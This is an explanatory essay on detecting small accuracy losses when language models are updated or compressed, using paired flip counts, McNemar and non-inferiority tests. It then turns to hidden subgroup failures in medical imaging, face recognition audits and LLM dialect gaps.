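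The standard error of the measured loss can be calculated by giving each question a value of 1 if only the old version answered it correctly, −1 if only the new version did, and 0 if nothing changed. The measured loss is the average of these values. If the versions are equally accurate, the expected value is zero, so the variance is the average of the squared values. The square is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so the variance equals the flip rate p, and the standard error over N questions is √(p/N). With 1,000 questions and a 10% flip rate, the standard error is 1 point, compared with 1.8 points if each version were tested on a separate set of questions.

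The tester can calculate an exact p-value by treating the flips as coin tosses, because a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss if the versions are equally accurate. Suppose that 60 of 100 flips are losses and 40 are gains, which is again a 2-point loss on 1,000 questions. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses 2.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.028 instead of 0.13. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, a version of the test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is one-sided because the tester is looking only for losses.

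### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed to detect a true loss δ is approximately

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V/δ²

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. V is the variance per question. For separate question sets at 80% accuracy, V is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For paired sets, V is p, the share of questions that flip. Detecting a 2-point loss takes about 4,950 questions per version with separate sets, and about 1,550 with a paired comparison in which 10% of questions flip.

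Smaller losses are much more expensive to find. The fault in the first section's example, which affected 0.8% of requests, lowered average accuracy by 0.32 points. Even at a flip rate of only 2%, detecting that loss takes about 12,000 paired questions. With separate sets it would take about 193,000 questions per version. The same formula gives the smallest loss that a test of a given size will detect 80% of the time:

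| Questions | Separate sets, 80% accuracy | Paired, 10% flips | Paired, 2% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 25,000 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

A test needs four times as many questions to detect a loss half as large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggested that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but his calculation was for a difference of 3 points, which is larger than most of the losses discussed here.

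For a loss of a given size, a higher flip rate makes detection harder, because the loss is then a small difference between the many answers that became wrong and the many that became right. Testers don't know the flip rate until they have run both versions, and a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public test records. The typical flip rate was 14% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 4.8% on GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. Detecting the same loss therefore takes nearly three times as many questions on MMLU as on GPQA.

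Pairing helps most when the two models are alike. It cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about 4 for the compressed models in Singh's collection. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five models from three companies and found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15.

### A test on real models

The fullest application of these methods to model changes is *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026). They compared Mistral Small 3.1 and two of Meta's instruction-following Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to versions altered to run faster or use less memory, mostly by quantization. They also tested a pruned version of the base 8-billion-parameter Llama, with many of its weights removed. The test set had 25,282 items from six benchmarks. For the larger Llama, they left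 out the mathematics benchmark because a formatting problem put even the original model's score near zero, which left 20,282 items.

They began with four changes to how they ran the smaller Llama: running the same command again, switching to other serving software, using one chip instead of eight, and moving to a different type of chip. The model always chose its most probable token, so in theory its answers should have been identical. Yet between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flipped. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

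None of the four changes caused a significant loss. In the plain rerun, 163 items went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, a difference consistent with chance.

The test did find a loss when the researchers quantized the smaller Llama's cache, the intermediate results stored for text it has already processed. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with 1,241 answers changing from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right (p-value about 0.00002). Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and a rule that tolerates any drop below 2 points would have allowed the change.

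The same change lowered the larger Llama's accuracy by 0.29 points (453 losses and 395 gains), with a p-value of 0.025. The paper's abstract says that the tests can "confidently" attribute losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for the 0.79-point loss, partly because of how the researchers combined their benchmarks.

### Combining several benchmarks

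Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one decision. One of these, the pooled test, adds up all the losses and gains as if they came from one large benchmark. It is the most powerful choice when a change lowers accuracy by a similar amount on every benchmark, but large unaffected benchmarks can hide a loss on a small one.

The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would make the worst of six benchmarks look that bad. It found a problem that the pooled test missed when the smaller Llama's weights were in 8-bit form. Overall accuracy fell by just 0.11 points (pooled p-value 0.21), but GPQA had 17 losses and only 4 gains, which gave a max-drop p-value of 0.014.

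Fisher's method falls between the two. It calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a known distribution, which is used to calculate a combined p-value. Three benchmarks that each give a weak p-value of 0.10 combine to about 0.03, because chance is less likely to produce three such results than one.

The researchers count a loss as significant if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. This raises the chance of a false alarm, which is guaranteed only to stay below 15%. To keep that chance at 5%, they would need one of the three p-values to be below about 1.7%. The p-values for the 0.29-point loss were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, so it would not have counted as significant. The paper also tests 13 altered models, so one borderline result is not surprising. A test this large could detect a loss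 of 0.3 points, but this example isn't firm evidence of one.

The same reasoning applies to the 3% drop that Anthropic found in 2026 after adding a length limit to Claude Code's instructions. If each evaluation had 500 questions and a 10% flip rate, an equally good version would score at least 3 points lower 1.7% of the time. Across 20 such evaluations, there is a 29% chance that at least one score would fall that far. If two models' flips were unrelated, the chance that both would fall that far on the same one of those 20 evaluations, as Anthropic's did, is below 1%.

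### Leaving out the questions that never flip

Questions without flips don't affect the calculation, so a tester can save money by not asking them. Kübler and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, then removed the 5,604 questions it got right every time or wrong every time. (The paper gives the number left as 6,807, but 12,032 minus 5,604 is 6,428.) The shorter test kept 89% of the flips caused by quantizing the cache and 86% of those caused by storing the weights in 4-bit form.

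This works well for changes that act like a little extra noise, since noise mostly affects questions the model was already unsure about. It is riskier for software bugs, because a bug like the one that made Claude drop its most probable token could cause errors on questions the model otherwise always gets right, which the trimmed test leaves out.

### Do flips themselves show harm?

Some researchers think testers should worry about flips even when gains and losses cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but every method except the mildest flipped many answers, up to 13.6%.

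Gains and losses balance so well because a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer is a loss, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. Wrong answers change more often because models tend to be less confident in them. In the largest Llama 2 model, the gap in probability between the first and second choice on MMLU averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

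Dutta and colleagues argue that users should not notice when a compressed model replaces the original, so testers should measure how much its behaviour has changed as well as its accuracy. They also report that models with many flips did clearly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that another language model grades. Multiple-choice accuracy had not revealed this loss.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even when nothing of substance has changed, as their reruns showed, so there is no natural baseline for the number of flips. Their results also show that flip rates do not reliably indicate lost accuracy. One 8-bit version of the smaller Llama flipped on 8.7% of items and lost no accuracy, while the version with the quantized cache flipped on 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. A limit of 5% would have flagged both. In the larger Llama, the quantized cache caused flips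 on only 4.2% of items, so the same limit would have missed its apparent loss.

Later evidence mostly supports this objection. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 69 compressed versions of two models had moved from their originals by comparing the probabilities each gave to the next token. Across all versions, those that had moved further scored worse. Among the versions closest to the originals, distance still predicted how many answers flipped, but not the score.

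That last result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers set the boundary of the "close" group where the correlation stopped being significant. Another of their results doesn't have this problem. When only one of two compressed versions solved a programming task, it was the version that had stayed closer to the original on that task in only 42% to 49% of cases. The researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes compressed models, and one of the two versions in each comparison was ByteShape's own.

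A flip count therefore measures how many answers changed, but average accuracy falls only if more answers got worse than got better. As Dutta and colleagues argue, flips can still matter to users when average accuracy stays the same. If 5% of answers get worse and 5% get better, a customer whose application depends on the answers that got worse is harmed. A subgroup may be too, if the losses are concentrated there.

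### Related questions and random answers

The formulas so far treat questions as independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller took this into account for Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. With a standard error of 1.34 points, DROP is about as precise as a test of 1,000 independent questions.

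This effect grows with the size of the groups. If each group has m questions, and the changes within a group have a correlation of r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions as it would if the changes were independent. Kotawala applied this to MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as groups of about 859 questions each. For one pair of leading models the correlation was only 0.036, but that raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. Among the top ten models, the benchmark could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs, up from four before the correction. The correction makes sense for a tester who wants to generalise to other subjects, but it is too strict if the product will only handle those 14.

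Random token choice adds further noise, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A tester can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Random answering then causes two-thirds of the variance in a single run, and asking each question four times halves the total variance. Miller advises against removing the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the probability of a right answer vary more between questions.

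Averaging is especially useful in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when pairs of models were compared, randomness in their answers typically added more noise than variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

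If a model gives the same answers in ten runs, counting each run separately multiplies the number of losses and gains by ten and shrinks the p-value, even though the extra runs add no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's results on each question. They then swap the two versions' averages on randomly chosen questions, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data show a loss as large as the real one.

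A test of this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used 24 runs per question. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context lowered its score by 7 points, which the test easily detected. Rerunning the unchanged model gave a score 0.47 points higher than the first time, so even 24 runs per question left noise of about half a point.

### Showing that a model is not worse

A small test will often miss a real loss of accuracy, so finding no significant loss doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. With 200 questions and a 10% flip rate, a test will miss a real 2-point loss 77% of the time. A company that releases every update for which it finds no significant loss could therefore approve more updates by testing them on fewer questions.

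The same problem affects some definitions of "lossless" compression. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtic and Alistarh, 2026) defines a model as "task-lossless" if it preserves benchmark accuracy within sampling variance. By that definition alone, the same model could count as lossless when tested on 200 questions but not when tested on 20,000.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the tester chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The test then assumes that the loss is at least that large, and the new version passes only if the data make this implausible. In practice, the tester adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss and checks that the total is below the margin. This total is the upper limit of the loss. Applied to the counts that Kübler and colleagues published, the rule gives:

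| Model and change | Measured loss | Significant loss? | Upper limit | Passes at 0.5 points? | Passes at 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.05 | No | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 70B, quantized cache | 0.29 | Yes (pooled test) | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B, quantized cache | 0.79 | Yes | 1.10 | No | No |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights, GPQA only | 0.59 | No | 1.90 | No | No |

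The absence of a significant loss for the 4-bit model on GPQA is misleading, because the benchmark's 1,192 questions are too few to detect the problem. Over all six benchmarks, the same model lost 1.73 points, with a p-value far below one in a billion. Conversely, the larger Llama with the quantized cache had a loss that was significant in the pooled test but small enough to pass at a margin of 1 point.

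If the two versions are equally accurate, a non-inferiority test needs as many questions as a test for a loss the size of the margin. At a 10% flip rate, that is about 1,550 questions for a 2-point margin and 24,700 for a half-point margin. If the new version is 1 point worse, showing that it is less than 2 points worse takes about 6,200 questions.

A tester who also wants to rule out a gain larger than the margin needs an equivalence test, which takes about 1.4 times as many questions for the same power. Singh presents his tables as showing how many questions an equivalence test needs, but his formula gives the smaller number needed for a one-sided test. He lists 2,164 questions for MMLU at a 2-point margin, whereas an equivalence test with 80% power would need about 3,000.

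Few developers state a margin. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents, that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance or came with the question-by-question results others would need to run a paired test on the tasks in the claim. Many of the claims may still be true. Ten of the 11 claims with enough information to assess were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula.

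A margin can also be too wide to be very useful. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to show that its two languages were equally difficult. All 12 models in that analysis passed, including four with significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A margin that wide may be reasonable for checking that puzzles are equally hard in two languages, but it would let a deployed model get much worse and still pass.

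How much loss is acceptable depends on how much harm errors cause. Small permitted losses add up if the tester compares each update only with the previous version. Four updates that each lose 0.4 points all stay within a half-point margin, but together they lose 1.6 points. Comparing each new version with the original as well would reveal the total loss.

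## Why does a model fail some subgroups while its total score stays high?

Comparing a new version of a model with the old one shows only what has changed. If both versions miss the same kind of tumour, the comparison won't reveal the error, however many patients have that tumour. Such errors usually arise during training.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. Each subgroup counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the cases, just as it does in overall accuracy. Suppose an adjustment lowers the loss by 0.02 for 95% of cases and raises it by 0.30 for the other 5%. The average falls by 0.004 (0.019 − 0.015), so training favours the adjustment, even though the loss rises 15 times as much for each case in the small group as it falls for each case in the large group.

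A large neural network can often avoid this trade-off during training by memorising its rare cases. It then makes errors on new rare cases, because it has learned the individual examples and not what they have in common. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) showed that, in a simplified mathematical model of the data, standard training can do arbitrarily badly on a rare subgroup. The paper also tested a training objective that focuses on the group with the highest loss instead of on the average. This raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by up to 15 points, so the average objective caused at least part of the problem.

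The best-known study of these failures is by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They proposed that a model does badly on a subgroup when the subgroup is rare, has less accurate labels, has faint distinguishing features, or lacks a cue that the model relies on.

### Rare subgroups

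In a fuller version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of rarity on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network to recognise only the broad classes, then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data and trained it again. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they did the same with mountains, accuracy on mountains fell by 19 points and accuracy on the broad class by 5.

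Dolphins make up a fifth of the marine mammals in the test, so their 14-point loss accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points. In practice a subgroup that is rare in training is usually rare in the test data too, so its loss would lower the average even less.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Before the researchers removed anything, all the subclasses were equally common, yet the worst trailed its broad class by more than 30 points. To check whether chance could produce such gaps, they shuffled the subclass names within each broad class. The variation between subclasses shrank by 66% on average, so most of it reflected real differences between kinds of image.

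### Inaccurate labels

A model learns the mistakes in its labels along with the correct answers. Suppose radiologists mark only 60% of worn joints as abnormal, and nothing in the images indicates which ones they will mark. The model then minimizes its average loss by predicting a 60% chance of "abnormal" for every worn joint, even though all of them are abnormal. If the test labels have the same omissions, the test will count many of the model's misses as correct.

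The 60% figure comes from MURA, a public collection of X-rays of arms and hands that radiologists labelled normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. A radiologist who reviewed the images again found that the original radiologists had labelled 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter much for treatment. They trained a network on 13,942 cases and got an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality they examined, so rarity doesn't explain the lower score. Part of the reason may be that early wear is faint and hard to see.

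In a cleaner test on CIFAR-100 images, the researchers gave a random wrong label to a quarter of the training images in one subclass. Accuracy on mountains fell by 17 points, even though random errors should do less harm than systematic omissions. The correct label is still the most common one, so a model with unlimited data would learn it. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 5 points, which could easily be chance if the researchers used the standard test set, with its 100 images per subclass.

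### Faint features

Some subgroups are hard to recognise even with good labels. A network trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 over all 643 fractures in the test, but 0.900 for the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses (roughly 4 of 12). Sensitivity was also low, at 0.911, for fractures in the neck of the thigh bone (cervical fractures), which made up 13% of the total.

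With only 38 subtle fractures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The difference from the overall figure was statistically significant at the threshold the hospital's model used, but the differences in AUC were not significant. A team that compared only AUCs would therefore have had no firm evidence of a problem.

Closing such a gap does little to lower the average loss that training minimises. Once a model recognises displaced fractures, the remaining cases are few, and each contains only a weak signal that the model must distinguish from normal variation in bone. Shrinking the images before training, a common practice, can weaken the signal further.

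Conversely, a strong visual signal can make up for having few examples and less accurate labels. Metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal MURA images and were labeled less accurately than fractures. But metal is brighter than anything else on an X-ray, and the network detected implants with an AUC of 0.98.

Faint features also create subgroups that a breakdown by patient type would miss. In a mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of shape. This held after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so checking sensitivity by race alone would not have revealed this weakness.

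### Misleading cues

The most serious case that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found involved pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain shows clearly on an X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had one, so a model could identify those cases by detecting the drain.

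The researchers examined a network trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The results were:

| Cases of pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and finding it is the main reason to use such a model. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched the figure published by the original developers of this type of model, and no one could tell from it that the model performed so much worse on the patients who still needed treatment.

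The published numbers don't quite fit together. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.91 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77). The reported 0.87 would fit a drain share of about 59% rather than 80%. This makes the 80% less certain but doesn't change the gap between the groups. The paper also reports that 90% of the model's alarms were correct when a drain was present, compared with 60% when it wasn't. This is weaker evidence than the AUC, because most patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, so even a poor model would usually be right when it flagged one.

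The drain is a spurious correlation, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what the model should detect. Minimising average loss encourages a model to use it. Once the model recognises drains, its loss on X-rays with drains is close to zero, and it learns almost nothing more about the lung from them. It has to learn the faint edge of a collapsed lung mostly from the X-rays without drains, which are far fewer. This effect, called gradient starvation, may bias standard training towards misleading cues, especially simple ones, according to research summarised in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025).

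The problem is difficult to correct when the subgroup is rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for making models ignore misleading cues. Most of its datasets had only two examples of each minority group for choosing the best settings. The corrected models did much worse in the final test than those examples had suggested. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. If a team tries 20 settings and each has that chance independently, at least one will almost certainly get both right by luck.

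### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this error auditing. It takes less work than labelling everything, and it can reveal subgroups that nobody had thought of. But the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and a dangerous subgroup with only a few cases may not show one.

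Schema completion means deciding in advance which subgroups matter and labelling them in the test data, as the researchers did for the hip fractures. A professional body could agree on a standard list, which would make different products comparable. But the work is expensive, and the list can only include subgroups somebody has thought of. It also goes out of date as new treatments and diseases appear.

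The researchers also tried to find subgroups automatically. They took the network's internal description of each test image, which is a list of numbers, and used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort the images of one class into two to five clusters of similar images. They then looked for two large clusters with very different error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

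Clustering failed on MURA. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, although it accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases overall. Metal implants were about equally common in both clusters. The method groups images by the network's internal representation of them, and if that representation barely captures a faint feature, images that share the feature are unlikely to be placed close together. Clustering may therefore be least useful for the subgroups whose features the model represents worst. Even where clustering succeeded, the researchers tested it on a subgroup they already knew about, and they left open whether it would help find a new one. Researchers have since developed more complex search algorithms.

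*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes checking subgroups as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But these checks can only cover the subgroups that the test data identify.

### Gender Shades and later audits

Outside medicine, the best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another. They assembled a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and tested the products on it. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

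This failure would have been hard to see in the overall error rate on older test sets. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, so a 34.7% error rate among them would have added only 1.5 points to the overall rate. They made up 21.3% of the new set, where the same error rate would have added 7.4 points. Breaking the results down only by skin type or only by sex would also have understated the problem, because each of those groups includes people for whom the software worked much better.

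The cause of the gap is less certain than its size. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a follow-up study that found the same ranking of groups, with the lowest accuracy for darker-skinned women. However, the study concluded from further experiments that skin type by itself had little effect. Other facial features or differences in the photographs may have caused the gap.

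The companies reacted to the publicity. A 2019 audit found that they had updated their products and greatly reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to the research review in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). The improvement may not have reached companies that nobody had audited. *Saving Face* (2020) compared Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai and found notably larger gaps in classifying sex at Clarifai, the only one of the three without an earlier public audit of that task.

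British police provide a more recent case, involving a different task. Their national database lets officers search for a face from a camera image among more than 16 million facial records, and POST, the UK Parliament's research office, counted 252,798 such searches in 2024. NPL (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, tested the search software for the Home Office. An article in the AI Incident Database gives the false positive rates at a lower setting of the match threshold. This is the share of searches that return a match although the person isn't in the database:

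| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people is an average of the rates for men and women, which differ 25-fold. The rates apply to a particular setting, so multiplying them by the number of searches would not reliably estimate how many people the police wrongly matched. Biometric Update pointed out that the software was a version from 2020 that its maker had since updated several times. The Home Office said that it had bought a replacement without statistically significant bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office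 and the police.

The problem persists across the industry despite newer software. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported that the leading products in the US government's latest face recognition tests had changed but differences between demographic groups remained.

### Can the best model on average be the worst for some?

A hospital choosing between several models will usually take the one with the best average accuracy. This is reasonable if models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, which is generally true across many models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the models that do better on familiar data do worse.

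The MIT researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. They measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data, then recorded which cases from a new source it got right. For chest X-rays, the new source was 71,433 images from a different institution. An algorithm then searched the new cases for a subset of a given size on which the generally better models did worst. It did this by minimising the correlation, across models, between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on the subset. Correlation ranges from 1, where the two accuracies rise together perfectly, to −1, where one falls as the other rises.

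The correlation was 0.85 across all the new chest X-rays, but −0.97 on a selected subset of 40,000, or 56% of the total. On those images, the models that had looked best were close to the worst.

In an MIT News article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, said that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", but that range describes a weaker result. For each task, the researchers reported the largest subset for which the correlation between models' average accuracy and their accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower. These subsets made up between 6% (sketches of objects) and about 75% (chest X-rays) of the new data. At −0.3, models with higher average accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but there are many exceptions, and the best average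 model need not be near the bottom.

The low end of the range is even less reliable. When the researchers compared only the models' rankings, which reduces the influence of unusual models, the correlation on the 6% subset was positive (0.35). It was also positive (0.28) on a subset with about 40% of the slides from one hospital in a cancer-detection task.

Selecting cases by performance also exaggerates how much of the data is affected. Suppose model A is 90% accurate, model B is 85% accurate and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 cases, A alone is right on 135 and B alone on 85. If the 135 are removed, B beats A on the remaining 865 cases, 98% to 88%. The better model is then worse on a subset with 86.5% of the data, even though the two models do equally well on most of those cases. The 55,000 X-rays behind the 75% figure could likewise include many on which all the models do about equally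 well, so the figure does not measure the share of patients for whom the best model is a bad choice.

The reversal is more than an artefact, however. The researchers chose the subsets using some of the models and measured the correlations on others, and a purely accidental pattern would not have carried over. The reversal also held for chest X-rays, though less strongly, when the two sets of models had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets. On the hardest cases it was mostly near zero but reached −0.44 for chest X-rays, so difficulty may explain a small part of the effect there.

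The study did not include a test on new patients. The researchers held back models but not images, so they could not check whether similar patients elsewhere would show the same reversal. The affected patients are also hard to identify. Some lung-lining abnormalities were only slightly more common in a selected subset than in the full set (68% compared with 61%). In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the usual positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of cases. In the published abstract they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

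### A system without the chest-drain problem

Hidden stratification can be avoided. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial system, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations. Its developers had trained it to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. A model that has to report drains and pneumothorax separately is less likely to confuse them.

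For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The researchers also tested the model on patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients X-rayed while lying down or half sitting. They repeated each comparison for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form. They had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 before testing, and every subgroup met it. The gap of 0.10 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found between all cases and those without drains would have exceeded that margin.

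The lowest AUC, 0.968, was for simple pneumothorax in patients who weren't upright. Position was the only one of the four characteristics the developers hadn't labelled in training, which the researchers regard as circumstantial evidence that broad labelling helps. They noted that the result could also be explained by air around the lung being harder to see when a patient is lying down. Radiologists can miss it for the same reason, so the labels in this subgroup may be less accurate and the true drop may be larger.

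Annalise.ai, which makes the system, funded the study, and nine of the 11 researchers worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Luke Oakden-Rayner, who had led the research on hidden stratification. The involvement of independent researchers is reassuring, but the results need to be confirmed elsewhere, because the test images came from the same population as the training images. A model can do well on images from familiar hospitals and still depend on cues that are missing at a new one.

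The study also can't establish that broad labelling helped, which would require training the same network with and without the extra labels. And since AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, the results don't show whether the model's scores were equally well calibrated in every subgroup.

### Languages and dialects

Language models have large gaps of this kind when they are released, probably mainly because some subgroups are rare in the data. Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text exists in it. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes translation, models scored 0.85 on average for high-resource languages and 0.51 for low-resource ones.

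The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is narrowing. Between the earliest and latest models in the benchmark, the average score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose by only 0.03, partly because it had little room to improve. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

Open-weight models seem to have a larger gap between languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text into another language and back. The leading open models scored above 88 for high-resource languages and below 50 for low-resource ones, which the researchers consider unusable. In the same study, scores on existing multilingual benchmarks correlated poorly with users' preferences, so even a separate score for each language may not show how well a model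 serves that language's speakers.

Dialects are harder to monitor than languages, because a service may record a conversation's language but rarely its dialect. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether open models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city. Their average accuracy was 4.24%, and the best model reached 6.27%. The same models defined English words with 86.89% accuracy, so they can define words, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of German.

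Models also have trouble with varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, struggled to identify which variety a user was writing in. The paper argues that a model that cannot tell Nigerian from Canadian English cannot reliably understand the user's request. That seems too strong, since people often understand a dialect they couldn't name.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it compares models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions in standard English and in other varieties of English. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in the other varieties fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU. The drops were especially large for Singaporean and African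 American English.

Those ranges overstate the net loss. They cover only questions that the model first got right, so they count every answer that changed from right to wrong and none that changed from wrong to right. Even a harmless rewording would therefore appear to lower accuracy. On the full set of questions the drops were smaller, but average accuracy was still lower in the other varieties than in standard English.

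## How can a forecast be right on average and wrong for a group?

Forecasts, such as a 20% risk of illness or a high of 31 degrees tomorrow, can be too high for one group and too low for another. These errors can cancel in the average.

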